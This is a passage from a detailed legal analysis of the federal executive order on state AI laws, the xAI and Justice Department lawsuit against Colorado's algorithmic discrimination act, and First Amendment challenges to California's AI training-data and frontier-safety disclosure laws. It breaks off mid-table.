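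Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on January 9, 2026. Baker Botts' *March 2026* (2026) reported two months later that the task force had not filed a lawsuit, partly because, under the order, the Commerce Department was expected to first identify laws for it to challenge. But the task force did not have to wait, because Section 3 lets it sue over laws on the Commerce list "if appropriate" without limiting it to them. The Justice Department later challenged Colorado's act in court.

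### The Commerce list under section 4

Most parts of the order are tied to the Commerce Department's evaluation of state AI laws. Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and to identify laws that the task force should challenge. A state with a law on the list would become ineligible for certain broadband funds and could lose other grants. Publication would also start the FCC's deadline to consider a disclosure standard.

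The secretary may list any law that he considers onerous and in conflict with the order's policy. He must include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment.

The phrase "truthful outputs" echoes the order's complaint about Colorado. The administration argues that a model may make accurate predictions that happen to disadvantage a protected group, and that a developer who changes those predictions to avoid liability makes them less accurate. The frontier laws do not create that pressure. A developer may train its model to refuse to give accurate instructions for making a weapon, but SB 53 lets the developer choose its own safeguards and holds it to what it has published.

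The disclosure category fits the frontier laws much better, because they mostly require disclosure. If the secretary concluded that any of SB 53's publishing or reporting duties might compel speech unconstitutionally, he would have to list the law, even though the order never mentions it. Colorado's act could also be listed because of its documentation and notice requirements.

A court would not have to agree with the secretary's view of the First Amendment. Listing a law would not suspend it, so California could continue to enforce SB 53 unless it lost in court or decided that the federal money was worth more than enforcing the law.

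### Broadband money and other grants

Section 5(a) concerns the BEAD broadband programme, which Senator Cruz had tried to use for the moratorium. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the programme, expected about $21 billion to remain after states had paid for their planned networks. These "non-deployment funds" can support activities such as workforce training, telehealth and technical help for rural businesses. The order required Commerce to issue, by March 11, 2026, a policy notice making states with listed laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

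A state with a frontier law would be in the same position as Colorado if Commerce listed both laws. A state can have much more money at stake than it spends on its networks. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that New Hampshire received $18.6 million for deployment and has nearly $200 million left for other uses.

Bullock thought the funding threat was the part of the order most likely to influence state legislation. He cited an argument from the debate over the summer moratorium that small conservative states with large rural populations need broadband money, while California and New York can afford to give it up. Roll Call noted that lawmakers aligned with the administration might take its threats more seriously. The threat could therefore do more to discourage a new frontier bill in a Republican state than to undo SB 53.

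Whether Commerce could lawfully withhold the money is uncertain. Congress set the formula for dividing BEAD funds and did not tell the agency to use them to influence AI policy. To link the two, the order requires the policy notice to describe how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband deployment. Bullock found this link implausible, since a transparency rule for AI developers would not stop anyone from laying cable.

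He compared the plan with the Department of Transportation's attempt to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. In November 2025, a federal district court in Rhode Island ruled those conditions unlawful because they exceeded the department's authority, were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act (the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions), and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

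States would find a BEAD case harder to win. The programme's statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, and in lawsuits brought under that statute a court can overturn a decision only for reasons such as corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid this limit by arguing that the agency had gone beyond the statute altogether, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. Even a state that won could wait years for its money.

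Section 5(b) is broader, and its effect is less certain. It directs every federal agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it may deny them to states that enact conflicting AI laws. Bullock estimated that discretionary grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion the federal government gives state and local governments each year, but he expected that the order could not reach most of them.

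A state that already had such a law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period. California could keep SB 53 but promise not to fine anyone under it. This part of the order does not depend on the Commerce list, because an agency can decide for itself that a law conflicts with the order's policy. The signed version added a requirement that agencies consult Sacks as they review their grants.

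### A federal disclosure standard under section 6

Section 6 directed the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. The wording is the same in the draft and the signed order. The White House deleted its criticism of SB 53 but kept this instruction, which is the one most applicable to SB 53.

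Bullock thought SB 53 and the RAISE Act were probably among the "conflicting" laws. Colorado's act was a weaker match because an FCC standard might have overlapped with its requirement that developers publish information about high-risk systems, but not with its duty of reasonable care or its right of appeal.

The effect on the frontier laws would also depend on what the FCC required. If it adopted weak disclosure rules as a ceiling, developers could avoid most of SB 53's reporting requirements, but if it adopted them as a floor, those requirements would stay in place.

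The FCC would first need legal authority, which it probably lacks. The Communications Act gives it power over telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr had said after the July Action Plan that the agency was "taking a look" at its powers, but it had never claimed significant authority over AI development. Bullock cited the legal scholar Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption but concluded that the FCC was highly unlikely to succeed. Recent Supreme Court decisions have also made it harder for agencies to claim new powers under old statutes.

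### The FTC and "truthful outputs" under section 7

Section 7 is the part of the order most clearly aimed at algorithmic discrimination laws. It directed the FTC chairman to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The argument is that such changes would deceive customers, and a state cannot require a company to do what federal law forbids.

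Suppose a lender's model predicts which applicants will repay a loan and rejects one ethnic group more often than others. On the administration's theory, Colorado's act could push the lender to change accurate scores into misleading ones. Bullock called the act "a pretty bad law" but rejected this theory. The act banned only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, so it could require a false score only if another valid law already did. A changed score also need not deceive anyone if the company explains to consumers how it works.

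He found no earlier case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. A policy statement cannot normally preempt state law on its own, though companies could cite it in court. The FTC released a proposed statement for comment on July 1, 2026, nearly four months after its deadline.

The same theory would be of little use against the frontier laws. They forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it is hard to argue that they require deception.

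### The exemptions in section 8

The draft simply called for legislation to preempt conflicting state laws, with no exemptions. In the signed order, Trump told Sacks and the president's science adviser not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on

- child safety;
- AI computing and data centre infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms;
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI;
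- "other topics as shall be determined".

Neither algorithmic discrimination nor catastrophic risk appears on the list. The procurement exemption could protect a small part of each kind of law, such as a requirement that state agencies test hiring software for bias or buy AI models only from developers that publish safety frameworks. The exemption would not protect Colorado's rules for private employers or SB 53's duties for developers with no state contracts. The White House could have added frontier safety under "other topics", but the order did not require it to.

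The exemptions also apply only to the proposal for Congress. ZwillGen's summary that the order exempts child safety from federal preemption efforts is therefore too broad. As Bullock noted, the wording would still allow the task force to sue over a child safety law, or an agency to withhold a grant because of one. He read the exemption mainly as a sign of the administration's preferences. On that reading, the White House wanted to reassure the child safety advocates who had helped defeat the moratorium, but offered no similar reassurance to supporters of algorithmic discrimination or frontier safety laws.

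### Two Republicans ask Commerce to list the RAISE Act

On February 19, 2026, three weeks before the Commerce evaluation was due, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked him to include three laws in his report: Colorado's SB 24-205, New York's RAISE Act and New York City's Local Law 144 (Evans, 2026).

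Two of the three, New York City's Local Law 144 and Colorado's AI Act, concern discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers in the city that use AI in hiring to assess their tools for disparate impact. The congressmen thought this requirement departed from established discrimination law. They called Colorado's requirements vague and technically infeasible, and cited a Colorado think tank's estimate that the act could eliminate 40,000 jobs by 2030. They also quoted Governor Polis's support for a federal law that would supersede state rules.

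They argued that the RAISE Act would slow innovation by regulating models before release. They also objected that it covers models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York", which they said would make the state a national regulator and raise concerns under the Commerce Clause. Neither objection concerned bias. They also wrongly said the act required mandatory annual audits, which appeared in earlier drafts but not in the final version.

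The letter shows that, two months after the White House removed its criticism of SB 53, two members of Congress read the order as covering frontier safety laws. They did not mention SB 53, but the omission is weak evidence of their view of it. They wrote as representatives of states with new AI laws, neither represents California, and they stated that their list was incomplete.

It is also unclear whether Commerce could have listed Local Law 144, because the order refers to "State AI laws". The House moratorium had explicitly covered local governments as well.

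### What Commerce and the FCC had done by late November 2026

There is no reliable evidence that the Commerce Department has published its evaluation. On March 5, 2026, S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) still expected it by March 11. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives March 11 as the publication date and includes Colorado's act and SB 53 among the laws listed, but no Commerce Department document has surfaced to support this. Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*, written after the deadline, reported that the evaluation was not public. The wiki may have mistaken the deadline for the publication date.

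The BEAD condition had not taken effect either. Lutnick told senators in April that guidance on the remaining money would arrive within a couple of months, and in June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised it for the summer. On September 3, NTIA published a policy notice, but it covered only a new round of construction in places that still lacked broadband. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reports that other uses of the money would have to wait for later guidance, which would also have to identify the states whose "onerous" AI laws made them ineligible.

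That guidance was likely to take months. Broadband Breakfast's *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want 'Course Correction'* (2026) reported that NTIA wanted a better idea of how much the new round would cost. It also reported that the process gave states three months to revise their lists of eligible locations and gave the agency another three to review plans after bidding. On September 30, Keith reported that six senators from both parties were pressing Commerce to release the guidance.

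California and Illinois were the last two states to win approval for their BEAD construction plans. The reported disputes were not about their AI laws, though the late approvals could look like punishment for them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026), NTIA objected to mapping errors and high costs in California and demanded that Illinois cut $100 million from its plan. Illinois had not yet enacted its frontier law at the time. NTIA had approved both plans by September.

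No FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard appears to have begun. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), dated November 29, surveyed federal action over the previous year and mentioned neither an FCC proceeding nor a Commerce list. The FCC had not missed a deadline, because its 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes the list. It could have started earlier, but the order did not require it to.

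Commerce's missing list matters more for the frontier laws than for Colorado's act. The Justice Department could sue Colorado and the FTC could propose its statement on truthful outputs without waiting for the list. But the BEAD condition and the FCC's deadline both depend on it, so two of the order's main ways to pressure SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still unused almost a year after Trump signed the order.

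## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, from federal lawsuit to replacement

On April 24, 2026, without waiting for the Commerce list, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's act, SB 24-205. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had filed the suit on April 9 against the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, the department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI regulation. The act was due to take effect on June 30, but Colorado replaced it in May, before any court had ruled on it.

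xAI and the government wanted the same outcome for different reasons. xAI argued mainly that the act compelled speech, while the government argued only that it violated equal protection. The difference matters for frontier safety laws, because a company could turn some of xAI's arguments against them, whereas the government's argument would not fit them.

### xAI's complaint

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains six constitutional claims: two about free speech, two about interstate commerce, one about vagueness and one about equal protection. None is a preemption claim. xAI argued that the act violated the Constitution directly, not that a federal statute displaced it.

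To sue, xAI had to show that the act applied to it. Recruiters can use Grok, its general-purpose language model, to summarise résumés, and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents. xAI argued that these uses made Grok a "high-risk" system under the act. The company's consumer terms forbid people to use Grok for automated decisions about credit, jobs or housing, but its business terms do not expressly forbid this. xAI also describes itself as a frontier developer, so a single company, and perhaps a single model, can be subject to both state frontier safety laws and state algorithmic discrimination laws.

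xAI chooses Grok's training data, decides which answers to reward and writes standing instructions for the model. In its main speech claim, the company argued that these choices are a form of expression, like those of video game designers and social media platforms, which the Supreme Court has protected. It argued that the duty of reasonable care would change what it expresses by forcing it to retrain or constrain Grok so that the model's answers did not contribute to a disparate impact. xAI added that the act took sides, because it penalised some unequal treatment while exempting efforts to increase diversity.

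The weak point in xAI's argument is the claim that a duty of care would force developers to change their models. A developer could earn a presumption of reasonable care by completing the act's documentation and reporting steps, none of which requires retraining. xAI could partly answer that the documents had to describe what the developer had done to mitigate discrimination, which suggests that legislators expected developers to do something. Colorado could also have argued that the act regulated hiring and lending, and affected speech only incidentally. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court gave the example of an employer who must take down a "White Applicants Only" sign because the law bans racial discrimination in hiring. That example fits an employer better than a model developer, who does not make the hiring decision.

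xAI's other speech claim attacked the duties to document, publish and report. The company argued that the First Amendment protects it from having to state even facts that it would rather not disclose. This argument does not depend on anything about discrimination. A developer could make it against the published frameworks and incident reports that SB 53 requires, and xAI had already sued California over a different law, on the transparency of training data.

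Companies could also bring the commerce claims against frontier laws. SB 24-205 protected Colorado residents wherever a company built or used the system, and xAI, which has no offices in the state, objected that Colorado was regulating work done elsewhere. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it refused to strike down a California rule on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

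### The Justice Department's intervention

xAI's equal protection claim gave the government a way into the case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States intervene in an equal protection lawsuit if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Weiser did not oppose the motion, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the day the government filed it, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026).

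That right applies to claims of unequal treatment on grounds such as race, religion or sex. A lawsuit against SB 53 would probably not include such a claim, because the frontier laws do not deal with how companies treat different groups of people. The department could still file its own lawsuit against California or ask a judge for permission to join a case, but it would need another legal theory.

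The government's complaint relied only on the Equal Protection Clause (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, 2026). The government did not adopt xAI's claims about speech, commerce or vagueness, and it did not argue preemption. The Justice Department's announcement did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The department did not immediately tell Axios whether the intervention was part of the task force's work. The choice of target still matched the executive order, which had singled out no state law except Colorado's.

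In that announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected to the act in much the same terms as the order. Harmeet Dhillon, head of its Civil Rights Division, said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal. Brett Shumate, head of the Civil Division, said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results", whereas the order had said only that the act "may even force" them to.

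### The equal protection argument

The government made two equal protection claims. In its main claim, it argued that the act compelled companies to discriminate:

1. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination included unlawful "impact", so a company could be liable for unequal results that it did not intend.
2. Deployers had to look for such results and correct them, even if no court had found them unlawful.
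3. Large systems inevitably produce some differences between groups. A company afraid of liability would adjust its system until the differences disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".
4. Jobs and university places are limited, so raising one group's share lowers another's. The company would be discriminating on purpose against the people who lost out.
5. A state that pushes companies into this needs the strong justification that the Constitution demands for classifying people by race or sex.

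The government also claimed that the act authorised discrimination. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination left out any system whose "sole purpose" was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". For example, an employer could have used AI to find and invite more Black engineers to apply for a job. The government argued that Colorado was letting companies treat people differently by race without giving the required justification.

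xAI read the exemption even more broadly. It claimed that a developer could escape the duty of care by building a model to promote diversity. The text does not support that reading, because a general-purpose model has many purposes, and inviting more people to apply is different from choosing among them. The exemption also could not override federal civil rights law. An employer who went on to select engineers by race would still have violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal ban on employment discrimination.

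The exemption was still the easier part of the act to attack. It allowed deliberate efforts to help some groups and used vague terms such as "historical discrimination", and the legislature made no findings to justify it. But a court that objected to the exemption might have struck it down and left the duty of care in force.

Colorado has not answered either claim in court. In April, the court suspended Weiser's June 12 deadline to respond. His office declined to comment to Axios.

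His best answer was probably that, as Bullock pointed out, the word "unlawful" limited the act to differences that another valid law already banned. Federal employment law has recognised disparate impact since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff starts a disparate impact case under Title VII by showing unequal results. The employer can defend a selection method by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and then loses only if it refuses to adopt an effective alternative with less impact.

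The government described Colorado's act as imposing liability on "statistics alone". The phrase recalls *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims about housing but warned that liability based only on a statistical gap could raise serious constitutional questions. The act did not impose liability on statistics alone if its word "unlawful" brought in the usual defences to disparate impact claims, but the government's argument would have been much stronger if a court had given the word no effect. Governor Polis read the act broadly when he signed it, complaining that it regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent".

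The government's argument has some legal support. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that disparate impact law and equal protection would eventually conflict, and the Supreme Court has since become less willing to accept race-conscious policies. But it has never held that disparate impact liability is unconstitutional. If the first four steps of the government's argument are enough to invalidate Colorado's act, they also threaten Title VII, which puts similar pressure on employers. Barnes & Thornburg thought a government win could limit what federal agencies, as well as states, may require.

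### Would the act have forced "false results"?

In a hypothetical case, a Denver employer buys a résumé screen from a software company and uses it on 500 male and 500 female applicants. The screen passes 300 men (60%) and 210 women (42%), so the women's pass rate is 0.70 times the men's. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, though not as proof that the employer broke the law. SB 24-205 did not set a ratio.

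The software company, as developer, would have had to give the employer documents describing the training data, the known risks of discrimination, how it had tested the screen and what it had done to reduce bias. If the company had received a credible report that the screen had caused algorithmic discrimination, it would have had 90 days to warn the attorney general and its known customers.

As the deployer, the employer would have had to assess the screen's impact, tell applicants about it and hear appeals from those it rejected. None of these steps changes a score, but the duty of reasonable care might have required the employer to change the scoring, depending on why fewer women passed.

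| Why fewer women pass | What reasonable care would probably have required | Would the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| The screen checks for a licence that the job requires | Document and justify the requirement | No |
| The screen marks down career breaks, which do not predict performance in this job | Stop counting career breaks | Yes, with no loss of useful information |
| The screen predicts performance, but another test does so equally well with a smaller gap | Switch to the other test | Yes, with no loss of accuracy overall |
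| The screen predicts performance and no comparable test exists | Document the evidence and keep checking | No |

Suppose career breaks explain most of the gap. Once the company removes career breaks from the screen, 59% of men and 52% of women pass, a ratio of 0.88. Some applicants now get a different result because the screen no longer considers something irrelevant to the job, but the new results are not false.

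The government used "demographic calibration" to mean a different response. The employer might keep the screen as it is and pass the same 510 people in total, but lower the pass mark for women and raise it for men. To reach a ratio of 0.80, it would have to replace 17 men with 17 women. Those men would lose their places because they were men, and the same score could pass a woman and fail a man.

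SB 24-205 could not have required the employer to set separate pass marks for different groups, because federal law would have overridden the requirement. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

"False" is also an odd description of many of these outputs. A prediction that an applicant will stay for two years can turn out to be wrong, but a pass mark is a choice about how many people to interview. A model trained on past hiring decisions may accurately predict whom the employer's managers would have hired but poorly predict who would do the job well.

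The administration's claim is reasonable as a warning that the law might have tempted some companies to overcorrect, but that is different from forcing them to produce false results. Studying whether a screen predicts performance costs money, and violations carried civil penalties, so a company might have narrowed the gap without finding out whether it was justified. Developers of general-purpose models would have had more difficulty. xAI, for example, cannot test Grok for every job a recruiter might use it to fill.

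### The freeze on enforcement

On April 27, three days after the government joined the case, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement that paused the lawsuit. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to implement SB 24-205 or its replacement. Weiser may not start an investigation or enforcement action over any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request, or in the 14 days after the ruling.

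The order applies to SB 24-205 and to any law that amended or replaced it in the 2026 legislative session. As written, it stops Weiser from acting against other companies as well as xAI, although Cooper and colleagues described the agreement as protecting xAI.

In the order, the judge noted that the parties agreed and that a pause would save them the cost of litigation. He did not assess any of the constitutional claims, so the order does not indicate that xAI or the government was likely to win.

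The pause has lasted because xAI's deadline depends on rules that Weiser has to write. In mid-November 2026, the docket showed no request for an injunction, no answer from Colorado and no ruling on the constitutional claims. The only filing since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal in October. The case remains open, although Colorado has replaced the statute that xAI challenged.

### The replacement statute

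Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. Broadband Breakfast describes it as "notice-based". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements" of the 2024 act.

A working group that Polis convened published a similar draft on March 17. It dropped the requirement to mitigate algorithmic discrimination and narrowed what developers had to disclose. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the 2024 act, told Axios Denver that the group had kept the act's framework and was trying to keep its important parts, according to Rocky Mountain Voice, a regional news site.

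In the hiring example, a rejected woman can learn from a notice that software helped screen her out, but not that men passed at a much higher rate. If the law does not require the employer or the software company to test the screen, perhaps nobody will ever calculate the ratio of 0.70. She could still sue under ordinary civil rights law, but she would have less reason to suspect discrimination and less evidence of it.

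The government's main argument depends on a duty to prevent disparate impact, so it has little force against the new act, which is built on notices. xAI's argument against compelled disclosure does not depend on such a duty, so xAI could try to use it against the new act. The April order allows xAI to amend its complaint before it asks for an injunction. The order also covers the new act, so the act's start date alone does not determine when Weiser can enforce it.

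### Federal pressure and Colorado's own objections

Colorado's own officials had been trying to change SB 24-205 since the day it became law. Polis signed its replacement 20 days after the Justice Department intervened in the lawsuit and five months after the executive order condemned the old law, but that timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit led to the new law.

xAI collected much of this history in its complaint. The company had an obvious interest in showing that the act was unpopular, but it relied on public letters and statements that are easy to check:

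- **May 2024:** Polis signed the act "with reservations". He worried about a patchwork of state rules, objected that the act covered unintended discrimination, and asked legislators to reconsider it before it took effect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups also warned that it would harm innovation.
- **June 2024:** Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez jointly promised to revise the act.
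- **May 2025:** Polis, Weiser, Senator Michael Bennet, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver asked legislators to delay it until January 2027.
- **August 2025:** Weiser called the act "really problematic". A bill in a special session would have replaced most of it with lighter transparency rules, but legislators agreed only on a delay to June 30, 2026.
- **October 2025:** Polis convened the working group that produced the March 2026 draft.

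The first two entries predate Trump's second term, and all of them predate the executive order. The failed bill of August 2025 also proposed replacing the duty of care with disclosure, so Colorado did not need the Justice Department to identify what to change.

The federal intervention may have affected when Colorado replaced the act. Legislators had failed to agree on a rewrite in 2025, and according to Rocky Mountain Voice, a replacement bill still had no number in late April 2026, with 16 days left in the session. Legislators passed one within weeks of the intervention. Cooper and colleagues had predicted that the lawsuit might revive efforts to amend or delay the act.

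But the session was ending and the act was due to take effect on June 30, so legislators had to hurry even without a lawsuit. The April order also eased the pressure on them, because Weiser could not have enforced the old act on that date. The lawsuit most likely strengthened a campaign that was already close to success. The lawsuit's only clear result was the freeze on enforcement.

Although Weiser agreed that the act was flawed, he announced after the executive order that he would sue if the administration withheld money from Colorado because of SB 24-205.

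### The FTC's preemption proposal

The administration continued to object to Colorado's law after the state replaced it. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy, as the executive order had instructed. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reported that the nine-page document targeted the revised act.

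Unlike the lawsuit, the proposal relies on preemption. The commission argues that a company may violate the ban on deception in Section 5 of the FTC Act if it secretly steers a model towards an ideological goal and away from what its users ask for or reasonably expect (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI*, 2026). In the commission's view, complying with a state law would not excuse the deception. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's act "appears to coerce" companies into altering their models' output. It argued that federal law implicitly overrides such a state law wherever the two conflict.

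The argument requires a real conflict between state and federal law, like the one generic drug makers faced in *PLIVA v. Mensing*. An AI company can usually comply with both. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by making truthful statements about its model's aims. The software company in the hiring example could tell employers that it had stopped counting career breaks and explain why. The 2024 act would have required it to document such a measure for them.

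The theory is even weaker against the new act, because a duty to notify people does not normally require a company to change what its model produces. The commission nevertheless cited Colorado's "recently revised" law as an example of a law that might lead a company to steer its outputs.

EPIC (2026) told the commission on July 31 that it had no authority to preempt state law. That objection is too broad, since a federal agency can preempt state law when Congress has given it the power. It is much stronger against this proposal, because the FTC Act has no clause that expressly overrides state law and a policy statement does not create new legal duties. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued more narrowly that the proposal exceeded the commission's powers under Section 5 and could not override state AI laws that Congress had left in place (EFF, 2026).

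EFF also argued that the proposal violated the First Amendment because it would let the commission judge which AI outputs were accurate enough. xAI made a similar objection to Colorado's law. If a developer's training choices are protected speech, a federal agency policing them for ideological bias faces the same constitutional problem as a state policing them for discrimination.

The comment period closed on July 31. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal.

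## Court challenges to AI disclosure laws

A company challenging a frontier safety law could reuse xAI's compelled-speech objection more easily than any other argument against Colorado's act. xAI was already making the same objection to a California law on training data. A federal appeals court heard that case in November 2026, and the court's reasoning could determine how easily a company can challenge SB 53.

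### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources and size of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law covers models released since 2022.

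xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes three claims:

- The law takes xAI's property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, by making it reveal trade secrets.
- The law compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment.
- The law is too vague to follow.

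A day after suing, xAI posted a brief summary that it said revealed no secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic also posted summaries but did not sue, as Sokhansanj (2026) noted in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement while a case continues. To get one, a company must show that it is likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. He found the trade secret claim too abstract, because xAI had not explained what was distinctive about its own datasets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He rejected the vagueness claim at this stage because the law lists what a summary must include, and because xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with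 ease in its own complaint.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding, and it matters most for the frontier laws.

### Three tests for compelled speech

The outcome of a compelled speech case often depends on which test the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three, listed here from the hardest for a state to pass to the easiest:

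1. **Strict scrutiny.** The law must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling state interest. Few laws survive this test.
2. ***Central Hudson*.** This test applies to commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
3. ***Zauderer*.** The state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and does not burden the company unduly. Most disclosure laws survive this test.

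Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. Its reach became less certain after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court rejected notices that California required at crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic. Companies now argue that even a factual disclosure falls outside *Zauderer* if its subject is disputed. Some also want to limit *Zauderer* to rules that correct misleading advertising.

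Bernal started with *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision under which a law that makes a company speak directly to the public faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He concluded that the training data summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he also rejected xAI's claim that the state was really trying to influence its models' outputs, since nothing in the statute required a company to change them.

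The judge then applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the *Zauderer* test, although he was inclined to see the information as factual and uncontroversial. He did not believe that training data summaries would be useless to every consumer, but he could not yet tell whether California had required more disclosure than it needed. He therefore found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough for an injunction.

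xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta replied in July that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. Some free speech advocates sided with the state. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

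At the November 18 hearing, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

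### What carries over to SB 53

The trade secret claim would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 has no such exception. It also applies to models released before the law existed, when companies could have expected to keep their data private, while SB 53 mostly concerns documents written after it took effect. Bernal's answer to the vagueness claim would also apply to SB 53, since it lists the topics a framework must cover.

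The comparison is less close for the speech claim, because a training data summary reports what a company did, whereas a frontier AI framework also explains what could go wrong and how the company plans to prevent it. Ninth Circuit judges have been more suspicious of laws that require companies to write about risks.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court ruled for the social media company against AB 587, a California law that required large platforms to report how they dealt with categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The opinion, by Judge Milan Smith, applied strict scrutiny because the state had chosen politically charged categories and made companies take positions on them. The judges suggested, however, that a state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies.

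*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is a harder precedent for SB 53. A California law required online services to assess the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce it. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the law required businesses "to opine on and mitigate" that risk. A frontier AI framework comes close to fitting the same description, with catastrophic risk in place of harmful content. The companies had to give their assessments to the attorney general but did not have to publish them, so a state cannot avoid strict scrutiny simply by keeping reports confidential.

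SB 53's disclosure requirements, however, concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas the children's law pushed companies to judge and suppress other people's lawful speech, which is itself a free speech problem.

A company could still argue that catastrophic risk is too disputed for *Zauderer* to apply. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit allowed Berkeley, California, to require a notice about radiation from mobile phones. But it later blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. A developer could also quote the White House, which called the risk behind SB 53 "purely speculative" in a draft order. California could answer that SB 53, unlike a warning label, doesn't make a company endorse the state's view of a danger, because a developer may write in its framework that it considers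 catastrophe very unlikely.

The requirements of SB 53 would therefore not all be equally easy to attack:

| Requirement in SB 53 | Why a speech claim might succeed | Why California might win |
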